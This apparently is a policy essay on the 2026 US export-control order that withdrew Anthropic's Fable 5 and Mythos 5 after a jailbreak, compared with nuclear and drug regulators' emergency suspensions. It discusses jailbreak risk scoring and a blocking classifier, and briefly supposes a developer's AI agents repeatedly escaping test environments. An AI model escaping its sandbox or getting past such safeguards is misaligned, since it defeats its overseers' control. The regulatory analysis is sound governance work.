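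Albergotti (2026), in *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*, reports that the White House issued the order partly because it suspected that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. This would help explain why the order covered Mythos 5, which already had fewer safeguards, so its users did not need a jailbreak. An Anthropic spokesperson said that the White House never raised this suspicion when discussing the jailbreak and the export controls, so if it was a reason for the order, the company had no chance to respond to it.

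### Total risk or added risk

The dispute depends partly on how one measures risk. An agency could measure how much harm someone could do with a model, or how much more harm they could do with it than with the tools they already have. The second measure is usually called marginal risk.

After the models returned, Anthropic published a draft scale for jailbreaks that relies heavily on marginal risk. It scores a jailbreak on how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how easily someone can turn it into a working attack, and how easily they can find out about it. If the first score is zero, the scoring stops and the jailbreak gets the lowest rating. A jailbreak's rating can therefore fall as existing tools improve. One that reveals a vulnerability no other tool can find may be severe, but it would rate zero a few years later, once every scanner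 detects that vulnerability.

Marginal risk is a sensible measure for an order against one product. If attackers can switch to another model the same day, removing Fable 5 protects nobody and takes a useful tool away from defenders. Under the total-risk approach, a regulator that treated any jailbreak as grounds for withdrawal would have to withdraw every capable model, which few people would accept, because no developer knows how to make a model completely resistant to jailbreaks.

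The problem with a marginal test is that every new release raises the baseline. Suppose five companies sell models that can all help with the same dangerous task. Each can truthfully tell a regulator that its own model adds nothing, so the regulator never acts, even though the five together have made the task much easier. Jassy reportedly made a similar point to Bessent, saying he was worried about the cyber abilities of all the leading models. A marginal test cannot deal with a danger that all the models share, so that danger requires a rule for the whole industry.

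The government's position was also partly about marginal risk. An administration official told Axios that other models were not national security threats because they did not surpass the bar Mythos had set. Both sides were therefore comparing Anthropic's technology with what was already available, but officials considered everything the underlying model could do if its safeguards failed, while Anthropic considered what this particular jailbreak had produced.

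A better comparison, between these two, would measure what a capable attacker could get from the model with this jailbreak that they could not get from other tools. To measure this, evaluators would have to push the jailbreak much further than Amazon did in its report and run the same tasks on rival models. A government laboratory with access to the model could probably get a first answer in days.

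### How the models came back

The order went out without an interagency review. Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who runs the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, confirmed this to a House committee in July and said the law did not require one, according to S&P Global (2026). The State, Defense and Energy departments review applications for export licenses, but they do not have to approve an is-informed letter. Kessler also denied that the order was based on a phone call and said it rested on the government's evaluation of the risks. Asked whether the bureau had done its own analysis, he pointed to CAISI. Jassy spoke to Bessent on June 11 and the letter went out the next day, so any testing of this jailbreak before the order must have been quick.

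Many more agencies took part in lifting the order. Anthropic's engineers were in Washington by June 14, and over the next few weeks the talks included CAISI, the NSA, the Treasury and the national cyber director, among others. Tom Brown, an Anthropic co-founder with technical expertise, handled much of the negotiation. The Commerce Department then relaxed the controls in two steps.

| Letter | Fable 5 | Mythos 5 | What the department could still do |
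|---|---|---|---|
| June 12 | License needed for any foreign person | License needed for any foreign person | Keep the requirement "until further notice" |
| June 26 | No change | No license needed for listed organisations, their foreign staff or Anthropic's foreign staff | Change the list at any time |
| June 30 | Controls lifted | Controls lifted | Reimpose them if circumstances change or Anthropic breaks its commitments |

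*US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (Albergotti and Smith, 2026) reports that the June 26 list included more than 100 US institutions, among them major companies and government agencies. Fable 5 returned worldwide on July 1. Mythos 5 remained limited to approved organisations, as it had been at release, while Anthropic worked with the government to add more.

In exchange, Anthropic committed to looking for and addressing security risks, working with the government on protocols for these and future models, and reporting malicious activity, according to a copy of the June 30 letter seen by Reuters (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). In its own, more detailed announcement, the company promised to give the government early access to its most advanced models and their safeguards, quickly share information about significant jailbreaks,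 provide staff and computing power for joint research, and help develop a voluntary industry standard.

It also trained a new classifier, which blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. When it blocks a request, Fable 5 users are told, and a less capable model, Opus 4.8, answers instead. But the classifier also blocks a larger number of harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging.

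The law firm Spencer Fane, which represented a customer that sued over the order, points out in *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) that the June 30 letter sets no criteria for reimposing the controls and guarantees no notice, hearing or appeal. This leaves Anthropic in a weak position, because "address security risks" could mean almost anything and the Commerce Department would decide whether the company had done it.

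### What happened to customers

Anyone using Fable 5 on the evening of June 12 saw their session end with an error. 9to5Mac reported that new sessions in Anthropic's own apps ran on the user's default model or Opus 4.8, but businesses that had built Fable 5 into their software had to change it themselves. The law firm Greenberg Traurig advised companies to reroute connections to both models, record when they had stopped using them, and check whether a supplier's product might still be sending requests to either model.

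The best-documented complaint came from Legion LegalTech, an American company that sued the government on June 23. Legion said in its lawsuit that it had lost access because of its developers in Canada, according to TechRadar's *'Way out of line'*. It also said that every further day without access disrupted its product and operations. Legion dropped the case once the models were back. Better identity checks would not have fully solved its problem, since the letter would still have barred the developers in Canada.

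Security teams also lost a tool. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that the removal stunted the cyber capabilities of American allies. Some European lawmakers called Washington's power to cut off access a "kill switch" and said it showed why Europe needed its own AI. In Axios' *Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls* (2026), Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, said the government had undercut its own programme to sell American AI abroad.

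There are no public figures for customers' total losses, but they were probably much smaller than they would have been for a model that companies had used for a year. Fable 5 had been on sale for a little over three days, so few businesses can have come to depend on it, and Anthropic's other models stayed online throughout.

### Was the order justified?

On the night of the shutdown, Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Anthropic was not neutral, since it wrote this standard while objecting to the order, but most people would want much the same from any regulator.

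The June order falls well short of it. The public learned what the letter required only because reporters obtained copies, and Anthropic says the letter did not detail the security concern. The company also says the government had approved Fable 5's release. Another account says officials merely did not object, but even then Anthropic had little warning that they would treat a narrow jailbreak as grounds for removal. The order had a technical finding behind it, and the government says it made its own assessment, but nobody outside the government can check whether that assessment supported an order this broad.

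The lack of a published explanation also made it harder to rule out that the order was retaliation against Anthropic. The supply chain risk label had followed the company's refusal to let the Pentagon use its models for domestic mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. CEPA, a policy institute, sees a pattern of pressure growing each time Anthropic declines a request. Sacks says the earlier disputes had nothing to do with the order.

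The case for the order as a precaution is stronger than its critics usually admit. By June 12, officials had heard from Amazon and at least five other companies about a model whose maker had described the underlying technology as dangerous. They could not know the extent of the jailbreak, and Anthropic had not agreed to pause. A mistaken shutdown can be reversed, but a successful attack on a bank or a power grid may do permanent damage. A White House official told Axios that "our hands were tied" (*They screwed us*, 2026).

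But that argument justifies only a short pause while experts test the model, and the order had no end date. The order also covered Mythos 5, which defenders were using to find flaws before attackers did. The talks produced a classifier that closes the gap, so Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer* goes too far when it argues that the shutdown did nothing for safety. Still, Anthropic could probably have built the classifier with the model online, or with only its cybersecurity functions switched off.

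A halt of a few days was defensible given what officials knew that Friday. The case for keeping Fable 5 offline until July 1 is much weaker, unless the government's tests found something worse than Amazon's did. Officials could still have acted that night with an order that expired after a week unless the department gave Anthropic its findings in writing.

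## Suspending a license at once: how nuclear regulators do it

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses civilian reactors in the United States, can order a reactor to shut down at once and hold the hearing afterwards. American nuclear rules have allowed such orders since 1962. No US agency has an equivalent licensing power over AI models, but the nuclear rules settle several matters that the June 2026 order against Anthropic left open, including how much evidence the government needs and how soon a company can challenge an order.

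### What an order has to contain

The procedure is in the Code of Federal Regulations at 10 CFR 2.202, *Orders*. To modify, suspend or revoke a license, the NRC must serve the company with an order that alleges violations, "potentially hazardous conditions" or other facts that justify the action. The NRC can therefore act against a dangerous reactor even if the owner has broken no rule. The European Commission, by contrast, can impose an interim ban on an AI model only if there is an apparent infringement.

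The order must also specify the proposed action, the issues for a hearing and the date the order takes effect. Unless the order sets a different period, the company has 20 days from the date of the order to admit or deny each allegation under oath and to demand a hearing. Other people the order may harm can request a hearing in the same period. In an AI version of the rule, they might include a developer's customers. The company can also consent to the order, but it then gives up its right to a hearing and to court review.

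Normally a company can contest an order before it takes effect. The NRC can make an order take effect immediately if public health, public safety or the public interest requires it, or if the violation was wilful. It must state its reasons in the order.

### Challenging an order that already binds

Before the full hearing, a company can ask a presiding officer within the agency to set aside the order's immediate effect. A rule from the NRC (2015) clarified who has to prove what at this stage, after one of the agency's judges warned that the old wording might seem to put the whole burden of proof on the company.

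The company has the "burden of going forward". It must file a motion, with sworn statements or other evidence, arguing that the order rests on "mere suspicion, unfounded allegations, or error". The NRC staff then has the "burden of persuasion". It must convince the presiding officer that adequate evidence supports the grounds for the order and that the order needed to take effect immediately.

To define "adequate evidence", the NRC cites a 2005 decision by its Atomic Safety and Licensing Board, which hears such cases. The evidence must be reliable, probative and substantial, but it need not be preponderant, meaning that it need not show the allegation is more likely true than false. The NRC can therefore keep a reactor shut on evidence that would not be enough to win an ordinary civil lawsuit. The low standard is easier to defend because it applies only before the full hearing.

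Suppose the NRC closes a reactor on March 1 and the owner files its motion on March 4. The staff must reply within five days, and the presiding officer should generally rule within 15 days, by about March 19. The officer can hear witnesses but cannot allow subpoenas or discovery, the process by which each side obtains the other's evidence. The reactor stays shut while the motion is pending because the officer cannot pause the order.

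Even if the owner wins, it cannot restart the reactor straight away, because the ruling goes to the NRC's commissioners and the order stays in force until they act. If the owner loses, the ruling is the agency's final decision on whether the order takes effect immediately, so the owner can take that question to court.

STARS Alliance and the Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade association, objected to much of this. They wanted the NRC to use these orders less often, define adequate evidence more precisely and give companies its investigation report and all its evidence. They also argued that wilfulness alone should not justify making an order effective immediately, and that a company that wins before the presiding officer should get relief unless the commissioners decide otherwise. The NRC declined, mainly because it had meant the rule only to clarify the existing procedure.

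The request for the evidence seems hard to refuse in principle, since a company can't easily show that an order rests on suspicion without seeing the evidence behind it. The objection to wilfulness is also reasonable, because a deliberate paperwork violation may deserve a severe penalty without creating any danger that has to end that day.

### Peach Bottom, 1987 to 1989

On March 24, 1987, an NRC regional office received a tip that operators were sleeping in the control room at Peach Bottom, a Pennsylvania plant with two working reactors. On March 31, the NRC ordered the owner, the Philadelphia Electric Company, to shut down Unit 3 within 36 hours. Unit 2 was already closed for refuelling and had to stay closed. According to the NRC's *Shutdown Order Issued Because Licensed Operators Asleep While on Duty* (1987), investigators had by then found that for at least five months, control-room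 staff, including supervisors, had at times slept or neglected their duties, particularly on the night shift. They also found that plant managers knew or should have known.

The NRC acted before the investigation was finished. The agency had confirmed the tip in the first phase of the inquiry, according to *Proposed Enforcement Actions Against Philadelphia Electric Company* (Stello, 1988). The investigators delivered their full report on December 9, more than eight months after the shutdown.

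The plant's record made it easier to act on early findings. The NRC's *Safety Evaluation Report on the Philadelphia Electric Company's Plan for Restart* (1988) reports that an inspector saw an operator apparently asleep in June 1985. A year later, the agency criticised complacency about procedures and proposed a fine for errors by licensed operators. It had already fined the company three times over violations involving staff errors. *Nuclear Regulation* (1989), a report by the General Accounting Office (GAO), the audit agency of Congress, counts eight notices of violation and $485,000 in penalties between 1970 and 1987.

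Victor Stello, the NRC official who wrote the shutdown order, relied on this history. In the order, quoted in *Naughty and Nice Nuclear Nappers* (Lochbaum 2018), he wrote that the company had been unable to correct a problem it knew or should have known about, so the NRC no longer had "reasonable assurance" that the plant would operate safely. He concluded that continued operation was "an immediate threat to the public health and safety". No accident had happened, and Stello did not have to predict a particular one. He based the order on the conduct of the people running the reactor, because the plant's safety depended on their attention.

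Getting the order lifted took two years. The company had to submit a detailed plan for operating safely before it could propose a restart. It sent one in August 1987, but in October the NRC's staff paused their review because the plan did not address the company's failure to find and fix its own problems. The company then reorganised, replaced managers up to the chief executive and submitted a new plan. The staff accepted a revised version in October 1988.

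On April 17, 1989, the commissioners voted 3 to 0 to lift the order (Los Angeles Times, *NRC Grants a 2nd Chance to Plant Shut for Napping*). The company still had to complete a list of technical tasks under inspectors' supervision. According to Lochbaum, Unit 2 stayed shut until May 22 and Unit 3 until December 11.

GAO found that the NRC had no general criteria for what it or a utility had to do before a restart. The NRC's chairman, Zech (1988), had told Congress that the agency determined the necessary corrections after each safety shutdown. At Peach Bottom, the company proposed the corrections and the NRC approved them. The main condition for restarting was then that the company carry them out. Setting conditions case by case let the NRC fit them to the problem, but the company could not know in advance what would be enough.

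GAO thought the NRC had handled the restart reasonably and asked it to write down the criteria. GAO wanted them to include at least an approved plan, inspections, an independent review and public participation. According to GAO, the NRC adopted guidelines with all four in March 1990.

In August 1988, the NRC proposed a $1.25 million penalty, the largest in its history, and fines of $500 to $1,000 for 33 current or former operators, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nuclear Operators Slept on Job; Fine of $1.25 Million Proposed*. The $1.25 million penalty was about 0.5% of what the shutdown cost the company, which was about $250 million, including plant modifications and replacement electricity. A suspension can be a much heavier penalty than a fine for a company that earns its revenue from one licensed product, even when the agency intends it only as a precaution.

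Customers kept their electricity because the company could get power elsewhere. The Pennsylvania Public Utility Commission (1987) removed $5.9 million in replacement-power costs for April 1987 from the company's charges and opened an investigation into who should pay the rest. The company said it would not seek to recover costs caused solely by the NRC's order. A business that loses an AI model may also find a substitute, but no regulator makes the developer cover any extra cost.

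### How often the NRC has forced reactors to close

The NRC had ordered nuclear plants to shut down at least twice before the 1987 shutdown at Peach Bottom, so Three Mile Island Alert's *Background to the 1987 Shutdown at Peach Bottom* is wrong to call it the "first and only" time the NRC did so.

| Order | Reactors | Reason | Time allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 1979 | Beaver Valley 1, FitzPatrick, Maine Yankee, Surry 1 and 2 | An error in calculating earthquake stress on pipes | 48 hours |
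| July 1983 | Browns Ferry 3, Brunswick 2, Dresden 3, Pilgrim 1, Quad Cities 2 | Pipe cracks found at similar reactors | 30 days |
| March 1987 | Peach Bottom 2 and 3 | Operators asleep or inattentive | 36 hours for Unit 3 |

The 1979 orders show how the NRC acts when the fault is technical. The NRC (1979) explained to a congressman that an engineering firm had used a computer program that let earthquake forces in opposite directions cancel out. That method is valid only if engineers know when each force will peak. NRC staff learned of the error on March 8, spent the weekend checking new calculations at the firm's offices, and issued the orders on March 13. They had been trying since the previous autumn to find out why two programs gave different results for the same pipes, but could not do so without seeing the computer runs.

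In a second letter, the NRC (1979) also explained why it had rejected milder measures. Running the reactors at lower power would not reduce the stress on the pipes, extra staff would not make the pipes stronger, and nobody could forecast an earthquake reliably enough to shut down in time. The June 2026 letter to Anthropic would have been easier to assess if the Commerce Department had published a similar explanation of why it could not restrict only the models' cybersecurity functions.

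In 1983, the commissioners acted after experts told them that at least 11 other reactors had potentially dangerous cracks, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Panel orders 5 A-reactors shut for faults in pipes*. The formal orders to speed up the inspections followed on August 26, according to a later NRC document.

The three rounds of orders named 12 reactors, at least two of which were already shut. GAO's *Nuclear Regulation* (1987) gives a total of five operating plants in 25 years. GAO may have counted sites instead of reactors and left out the 1983 inspections, which would give four sites in 1979 plus Peach Bottom. On either count, forced shutdowns were rare in an industry that had 107 operating reactors by 1987. Peach Bottom may well have been the first shutdown the NRC ordered because of how the plant's staff behaved.

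These totals understate the NRC's influence, because the threat of an order is often enough to close a plant. An NRC official told GAO that the agency first talks to the utility and, if that fails, can require it to show why the plant should stay open. Utilities had closed plants at that stage, before any shutdown order. But in 1983 the operators had refused repeated requests to close voluntarily, according to an anonymous source in NZPA's *N-reactors must close*.

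An agency may also rarely suspend licenses because it is too hesitant. GAO examined five other plants with long records of serious safety problems and found that the NRC had closed none of them. Four of them stopped only after a safety incident or when the utility decided to close the plant. In 1986, a congressional subcommittee asked the commissioners to define an undue risk, and they could not agree. Between fiscal years 1981 and 1986, the NRC found 12,170 violations and issued 16 enforcement orders, only some of which required a plant to stop.

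A later case shows how an order can fail before the agency issues it. In 2001, the NRC's staff prepared an immediately effective order to close the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio by December 31 because of possible cracks in nozzles on the reactor vessel. Travers told the commissioners in *Issuance of Order Regarding Response to Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) Bulletin 2001-01* that the staff intended to issue it. The owner resisted, and the NRC shelved the order and let the plant run until February 16, 2002, according to NIRS, an anti-nuclear campaign group. Workers then discovered that acid had eaten a deep cavity into the vessel's steel lid. A jury later convicted a former plant employee of making false statements to the NRC.

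ENR's *NRC Chairman Blasts IG Report on Ohio Nuclear Plant* reports that the NRC's inspector general blamed the delay largely on the staff's concern about the owner's finances. The commissioners rejected most of the criticism. In *Report on NRC's Regulation of Davis-Besse*, Meserve (2003) conceded that one of the five findings was partly correct and called the others "unjustified, unfair, and misleading". Whatever the staff's motives, the NRC accepted a later date even though it had the legal power to act and a finished draft. Officials deciding whether to switch off a major AI model would face similar pressure from a developer whose revenue depended on it.

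### Taking back the fuel or taking over the plant

An order to stop is weaker if the company keeps everything it needs to start again, so the NRC can also take back special nuclear material, which includes plutonium and enriched uranium. Under 10 CFR 70.81, it can immediately retake all such material from a company when it revokes, suspends or modifies the company's license. In cases of extreme importance to national security or public health and safety, it can take the material before going through the usual administrative procedures.

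If the public still needs a plant whose owner has lost its license, Section 188 of the Atomic Energy Act lets the NRC order the government to take possession of the plant and run it for as long as the need lasts, or until a new license takes effect. The NRC must first consult the state or federal agency that regulates the plant, and the government must pay just compensation for using it.

This power is most useful when the owner is the problem. If a utility lost its license for lying to inspectors, a competent operator could run the same reactor safely, but changing the operator would not help if the reactor vessel had cracked. Similarly, a government might reasonably keep a hospital's AI model running after its developer lost a license for falsifying safety reports, but not if the model itself was dangerous. The government would also need the weights, suitable computers and people who knew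 how to run the service, which may be harder to obtain quickly than at a power plant, where the workforce is already on site.

### Where the comparison with AI holds and where it fails

The closest AI equivalent to a reactor is a model that runs only on its developer's servers, because one company can switch it off. A model is easier to restart than a reactor. Anthropic restored Fable 5 the day after the Commerce Department lifted its controls, whereas Peach Bottom's Unit 3 needed almost eight more months.

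The NRC's procedure could apply to such a model with few changes. If Anthropic had been able to file a challenge on the night of June 12, it could have expected a ruling by about June 27, three days before the government lifted the controls. The company would have gained little time, but the government would have had to state its allegations in the order and defend them with evidence.

Peach Bottom also suggests a way to deal with bad practices that affect more than one model. The NRC acted because it no longer trusted the company to run the plant. An AI agency with a similar power could suspend a developer's license to test advanced models if the developer's AI agents kept escaping from test environments. The suspension would also cover the developer's next model.

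Inspection is harder to reproduce. By 1987, the NRC had at least one full-time inspector at every operating plant, but it still needed a tip to discover that operators at Peach Bottom had been sleeping on duty for months. One senior resident inspector told GAO that it was impossible to check whether the utility was complying with every rule. An AI agency with nobody stationed at the developer would depend even more on tips from employees, customers and rivals. It would need a way to check them quickly, as the NRC checked its tip in the week before its order.

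The power to retake nuclear material has no good equivalent for model weights. Reactor fuel is scarce and heavily controlled, and once the NRC has removed it, the owner can't run the reactor. If an agency seized a developer's copy of the weights, every other copy would still work. Chips are a closer match for fuel, so an agency might order data centres not to run a particular model. But that order would not stop people with enough hardware of their own.

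The comparison is weakest for open-weight models. A reactor stays where it was built, and the NRC can send someone to confirm that it is off. An immediately effective order against the developer of an open-weight model could stop that company from releasing new versions or offering further downloads, but it could not stop people from using copies they already have.

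## Withdrawing an approved product: how drug regulators do it

Unlike a reactor, a drug is already in pharmacies and people's homes when a regulator learns of a problem. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides what drugs companies can sell in the United States, therefore has to stop further sales and deal with what people have already bought.

### From a request to an emergency order

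The fastest way for a regulator to get a drug withdrawn is often to ask its maker to do it. Makers tend to agree when they expect to lose a formal dispute. Fortune (2023) reports that until that year, makers of drugs approved on promising early data had always withdrawn them once the FDA made clear that it would otherwise order their removal.

The maker has to recall supplies already sold. The FDA also counts correcting a product as a recall. It sorts recalls into three classes by how dangerous the product is. Class I products have a reasonable probability of causing serious harm or death. In Class II, the harm is likely to be temporary or reversible, or the chance of serious harm is remote. Class III products are unlikely to hurt anyone.

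The FDA's power to compel a recall depends on the type of product, not the recall's class. The agency can order recalls of dangerous medical devices, food, controlled substances such as opioids, and biologics (products such as vaccines that come from living organisms). For most ordinary drugs it can only request a recall, even in Class I. If the company refuses, the FDA can warn the public and ask a court to seize the product.

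A formal withdrawal of approval ends the maker's right to sell the drug. The grounds in 21 U.S.C. 355(e) include a lack of substantial evidence that the drug works and an untrue statement in the application (Social Security Administration, *P.L. 75–717*, 1938). The FDA must first notify the maker and offer a hearing (eCFR, *Withdrawal of approval of an application or abbreviated application*), and the process can take years.

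Under the same section of the law, the health secretary can suspend an approval immediately if there is an "imminent hazard to the public health" and hold an expedited hearing afterwards, much as the NRC can with a reactor license. The secretary cannot delegate this decision to the FDA. The suspension also covers the drug's generic versions, according to eCFR.

### Phenformin and the meaning of "imminent"

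Phenformin was a pill that controlled blood sugar in adults with diabetes. It could also cause lactic acidosis, a build-up of acid in the blood that killed about half of the patients who developed it. In October 1976, the FDA's advisers unanimously recommended removing the drug. On April 22, 1977, the Health Research Group, a consumer organisation, petitioned the secretary to suspend it. The FDA began an ordinary withdrawal on May 6 and held a public hearing on the petition a week later. The secretary suspended the approvals on July 25, three months after the petition.

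Seven doctors and six patients sued, but in *Memorandum and Order*, federal judge Corcoran refused to block the suspension. The secretary had relied on FDA estimates that phenformin would kill 4 to 60 people a month, and that 10 to 700 people could die before an ordinary withdrawal was complete. Even the lowest estimate of the death rate was five times the rate for other widely used drugs that can kill when people take them properly.

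The doctors and patients argued that the hazard could not be imminent because much of the data had long been available. The judge replied that a hazard is imminent if serious harm is substantially likely before the ordinary procedure could realistically finish, even if there is no crisis. On this reading, more dangers qualify for emergency action when the ordinary procedure is slower.

For AI, the FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's draft bill both require an "imminent" risk. If courts read the word as Corcoran did, a danger expected in six months could qualify when ordinary proceedings would take a year. Congress could settle the question by defining "imminent".

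The secretary had considered five things:

- how severe the harm would be while the ordinary procedure ran its course
- how likely that harm was
- what would happen to current patients if the drug suddenly disappeared
- whether the drug would probably lose its approval in the end
- whether some other measure could protect the public

The plaintiffs also objected that other drugs might be just as hazardous, but the judge saw nothing unreasonable in acting on phenformin first. Anthropic made a similar argument about rival models in June 2026. This ruling suggests that Anthropic's argument might have failed in court, although the argument is stronger when users can switch to an equally dangerous product the same day.

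The secretary allowed 90 days for general sales of phenformin to end, and a limited distribution system was to supply the few patients for whom the benefits outweighed the risks. The statute mentions neither arrangement, but Corcoran found both reasonable and held that the power to suspend implied them.

Nobody had used the imminent-hazard power before. In the 1980s, a later secretary, Margaret Heckler, rejected the same group's petition to ban two anti-inflammatory drugs. She instead chose new labels with more information about risks and appropriate uses, according to Pink Sheet's *Phenylbutazone/Oxyphenbutazone Labeling Revisions Requested by Heckler*.

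### Makena: 30 months from proposal to decision

Under accelerated approval, the FDA can approve a drug for a serious condition on early evidence that it will probably help, and require the maker to confirm the benefit later. Makena, an injection meant to prevent premature birth, received accelerated approval on February 3, 2011. A trial of 463 women had found that fewer of those who received the drug gave birth before 37 weeks (Buhay, Taylor and colleagues, *FDA Briefing Document*, 2024). The trial had not shown that their babies were healthier, so the FDA required a second one to find out.

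The results of the second trial, of 1,708 women, came out in 2019, three years late, according to *FDA withdraws pre-term birth drug Makena* (Craven, 2023). They showed no benefit. About 11.0% of women on Makena gave birth before 35 weeks, compared with 11.5% on a placebo. In the Makena group, 5.4% of babies died or had serious complications, compared with 5.2% in the placebo group.

On October 5, 2020, the FDA proposed withdrawing Makena's approval. The maker requested a hearing nine days later, and the agency took ten months to grant one. *Presiding Officer's Written Report Summarizing Public Hearing and Providing Recommendations* (Witten, 2023) describes a further year of preparation, including disputes over documents and consultations about who should sit on the advisory committee. The hearing lasted three days in October 2022. All 15 voting members of the committee agreed that the second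 trial had not confirmed a benefit to babies, and even the company accepted this. Makena kept its approval until the final decision on April 6, 2023.

A month before the decision, Covis, which by then owned the drug, offered to withdraw it voluntarily. It wanted a wind-down period so that patients could finish their 21-week course, according to Axios' *FDA pulls Makena approval, leaves patients without preterm birth treatment* (2023). It also wanted to use up its remaining stock. The FDA refused and made the withdrawal effective immediately. Its drug centre preferred a formal order because Covis had offered to withdraw the drug only "at some point in the future", and because an order would remove the generic versions at the same time, according to Pink Sheet's *Makena*. Daniel Aaron of Harvard Law School told Craven that the company's offer was probably just a way to extend sales.

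Phenformin had a 90-day phase-out even though it was killing people, while Makena had none. The difference makes sense given what patients stood to lose. People with diabetes needed time to change treatments safely, whereas the FDA had concluded that Makena had no demonstrated benefit.

The decision also left patients a way to keep getting the drug. Pharmacists can prepare, or compound, some drugs without FDA approval, unless the drug is on a list of products withdrawn as unsafe or ineffective. In July 2024, almost 16 months after the decision, FDA staff were still only recommending that Makena's active ingredient be added to the list, and only for its use in preventing premature birth. The ingredient remained approved for other uses, including treating advanced uterine cancer.

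### The 2022 reform and the withdrawal of Pepaxto

Congress rewrote the rules for accelerated approvals in December 2022, too late to affect Makena. Under the U.S. Code's *Expedited approval of drugs for serious or life-threatening diseases or conditions*, the FDA must now set the conditions of any required follow-up study by the date of approval. These can include the number of patients and a completion date. The agency can also require the study to be under way before it approves the drug. If the maker does not pursue the study diligently, the FDA can withdraw approval for that reason alone.

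The new procedure does not require a full public hearing. The maker gets an explanation, a meeting and a written appeal to the FDA commissioner or to an official who took no part in proposing the withdrawal. The public can comment, and the maker can ask for an advisory committee unless one has already advised on the matter. The law sets no deadlines for these steps.

The FDA first used the procedure against Pepaxto, a drug for the blood cancer multiple myeloma. The final decision came on February 23, 2024, 231 days after the proposal (Tobolowsky and Butler, 2024, *FDA Flexes its New FDORA Muscles in Withdrawing an Accelerated Approval*). Under the old rules, withdrawing Makena took 30 months, and withdrawing Avastin's approval for breast cancer in 2011 took 11 months. Avastin stayed on the market for other cancers.

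But most of the delay with Pepaxto came before the formal procedure began. The maker, Oncopeptides, sent the FDA the main results of its failed trial on May 7, 2021. That October it asked to withdraw the drug, and the FDA cancelled a meeting of its advisers. Oncopeptides changed its mind in January 2022. The advisers met that September and voted 14 to 2 that the drug's balance of benefits and risks was unfavourable. In December 2022 the FDA asked the company to withdraw the drug, according to Targeted Oncology. Seven months later it proposed a forced withdrawal. Pepaxto lost its approval more than 33 months after the FDA received the results.

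The evidence that Pepaxto harmed patients was suggestive but imprecise. Median survival was about five months shorter with Pepaxto than with the comparison treatment, but according to the FDA's *Final Decision on the Proposal to Withdraw Approval of Pepaxto* (2024), the data were consistent with anything from a 15% lower to a 44% higher death rate. The maker's failure to confirm a benefit was sufficient grounds for withdrawal, so the FDA did not need to prove that the drug shortened lives. The agency also refused to leave Pepaxto on sale while the company ran another study.

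### Ixchiq: suspended a week after new reports

Ixchiq is a vaccine against chikungunya, a mosquito-borne disease that causes fever and severe joint pain. It contains a live, weakened form of the virus. The FDA gave it accelerated approval in November 2023. In May 2025, after reports of serious reactions, federal health agencies recommended pausing its use in people aged 60 and over. On August 6 the FDA (2025) lifted the pause and approved a label with stronger warnings and new limits on use, but it suspended the license on August 22.

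The FDA (2025) wrote to the maker, Valneva, explaining what had changed in those 16 days. It had based the relabelling decision on reports received up to July 16. On August 15, officials learned of four more serious cases, including a 55-year-old man with possible meningitis whose only known condition was high blood pressure. The agency now had 32 serious reports, including 21 hospitalisations and three deaths. Laboratory tests had found the vaccine's strain of the virus in five of the cases, one of them fatal.

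A biologics license is easier to suspend than an ordinary drug approval. The head of the FDA's biologics centre could act alone on "reasonable grounds to believe" that the vaccine was unsafe and a danger to health. The centre gave Valneva the order to stop shipping by telephone and confirmed it in the letter. Valneva also had to notify distributors that had received the vaccine in the previous 60 days and to give the FDA its delivery records.

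The company then waited almost five months without learning the outcome of its formal response, according to Valneva (2026). The NRC's rules, by contrast, generally call for a ruling within 15 days on a challenge to an order's immediate effect. In January 2026 the FDA put a hold on clinical studies of Ixchiq because of a newly reported case abroad, and Valneva gave up the US license. A spokesperson told Fierce Pharma that the decision was permanent (*Valneva withdraws chikungunya vaccine Ixchiq from US amid new FDA investigation*).

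The FDA's *Biologics License Voluntary Revocation/Release of Postmarketing Requirements and Commitment* (2026) shows a drawback of revoking a license at the company's request. When the agency revoked Valneva's license, it also released the company from all its outstanding study obligations, including a trial that would have measured severe reactions in at least 10,000 vaccinated people. Valneva said it still intended to carry out its planned studies, but the FDA could no longer require them.

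Ixchiq kept its license for longer in other countries. The United Kingdom licensed it in February 2025 (Marshall, 2026, *Chikungunya vaccine withdrawn after safety review*) and revoked the license in October 2026. It based that decision on safety data that regulators already had, according to Valneva (2026). The vaccine kept its approvals in the European Union, Canada and Brazil. An AI developer that lost its license in one country could likewise point to others that still allowed its model.

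| Product | Power used | From first formal step or new reports to order | From earlier warning to order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phenformin | Imminent-hazard suspension | 3 months from the petition | 9 months from the advisers' recommendation |
| Makena | Withdrawal after a full hearing | 30 months from the proposal | More than 3 years from the failed trial |
| Pepaxto | Withdrawal under the 2022 law | 7.5 months from the proposal | More than 33 months from the trial results |
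| Ixchiq | Suspension of a biologics license | 7 days from the new reports | 3.5 months from the recommended pause |

### Lotronex: back on sale with restrictions

A withdrawn drug can also return on stricter terms. Lotronex, a drug for women who have irritable bowel syndrome with diarrhoea, went on sale in early 2000. Its maker withdrew it that November after reports of severe constipation and reduced blood flow to the bowel, including some deaths. Patients campaigned for its return because nothing else had worked for them. In June 2002, the FDA allowed it back for women with severe symptoms that other treatments had not relieved. Doctors had to enrol in a special prescribing programme, and patients had to sign an agreement showing that they understood the risks.

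An agency could do something similar with a hosted model. Mythos 5 came back in June 2026 for a list of named organisations before the government lifted its controls completely. This approach requires the developer to control who uses the model, so it would not work for weights that anyone can download. Regulators also need to monitor restrictions once they are in place. Ixchiq's new label had been in place for only 16 days when the FDA decided that it was not enough.

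### What an AI regulator could borrow

The FDA could act on Ixchiq within a week because it already had a system for collecting reports of suspected harm. An AI agency would need a similar system and figures on how many people use each model. Ten serious incidents would be alarming for a model with 1,000 users but might be unremarkable for one with 100 million. The phenformin estimates were useful because they gave deaths per 1,000 patients.

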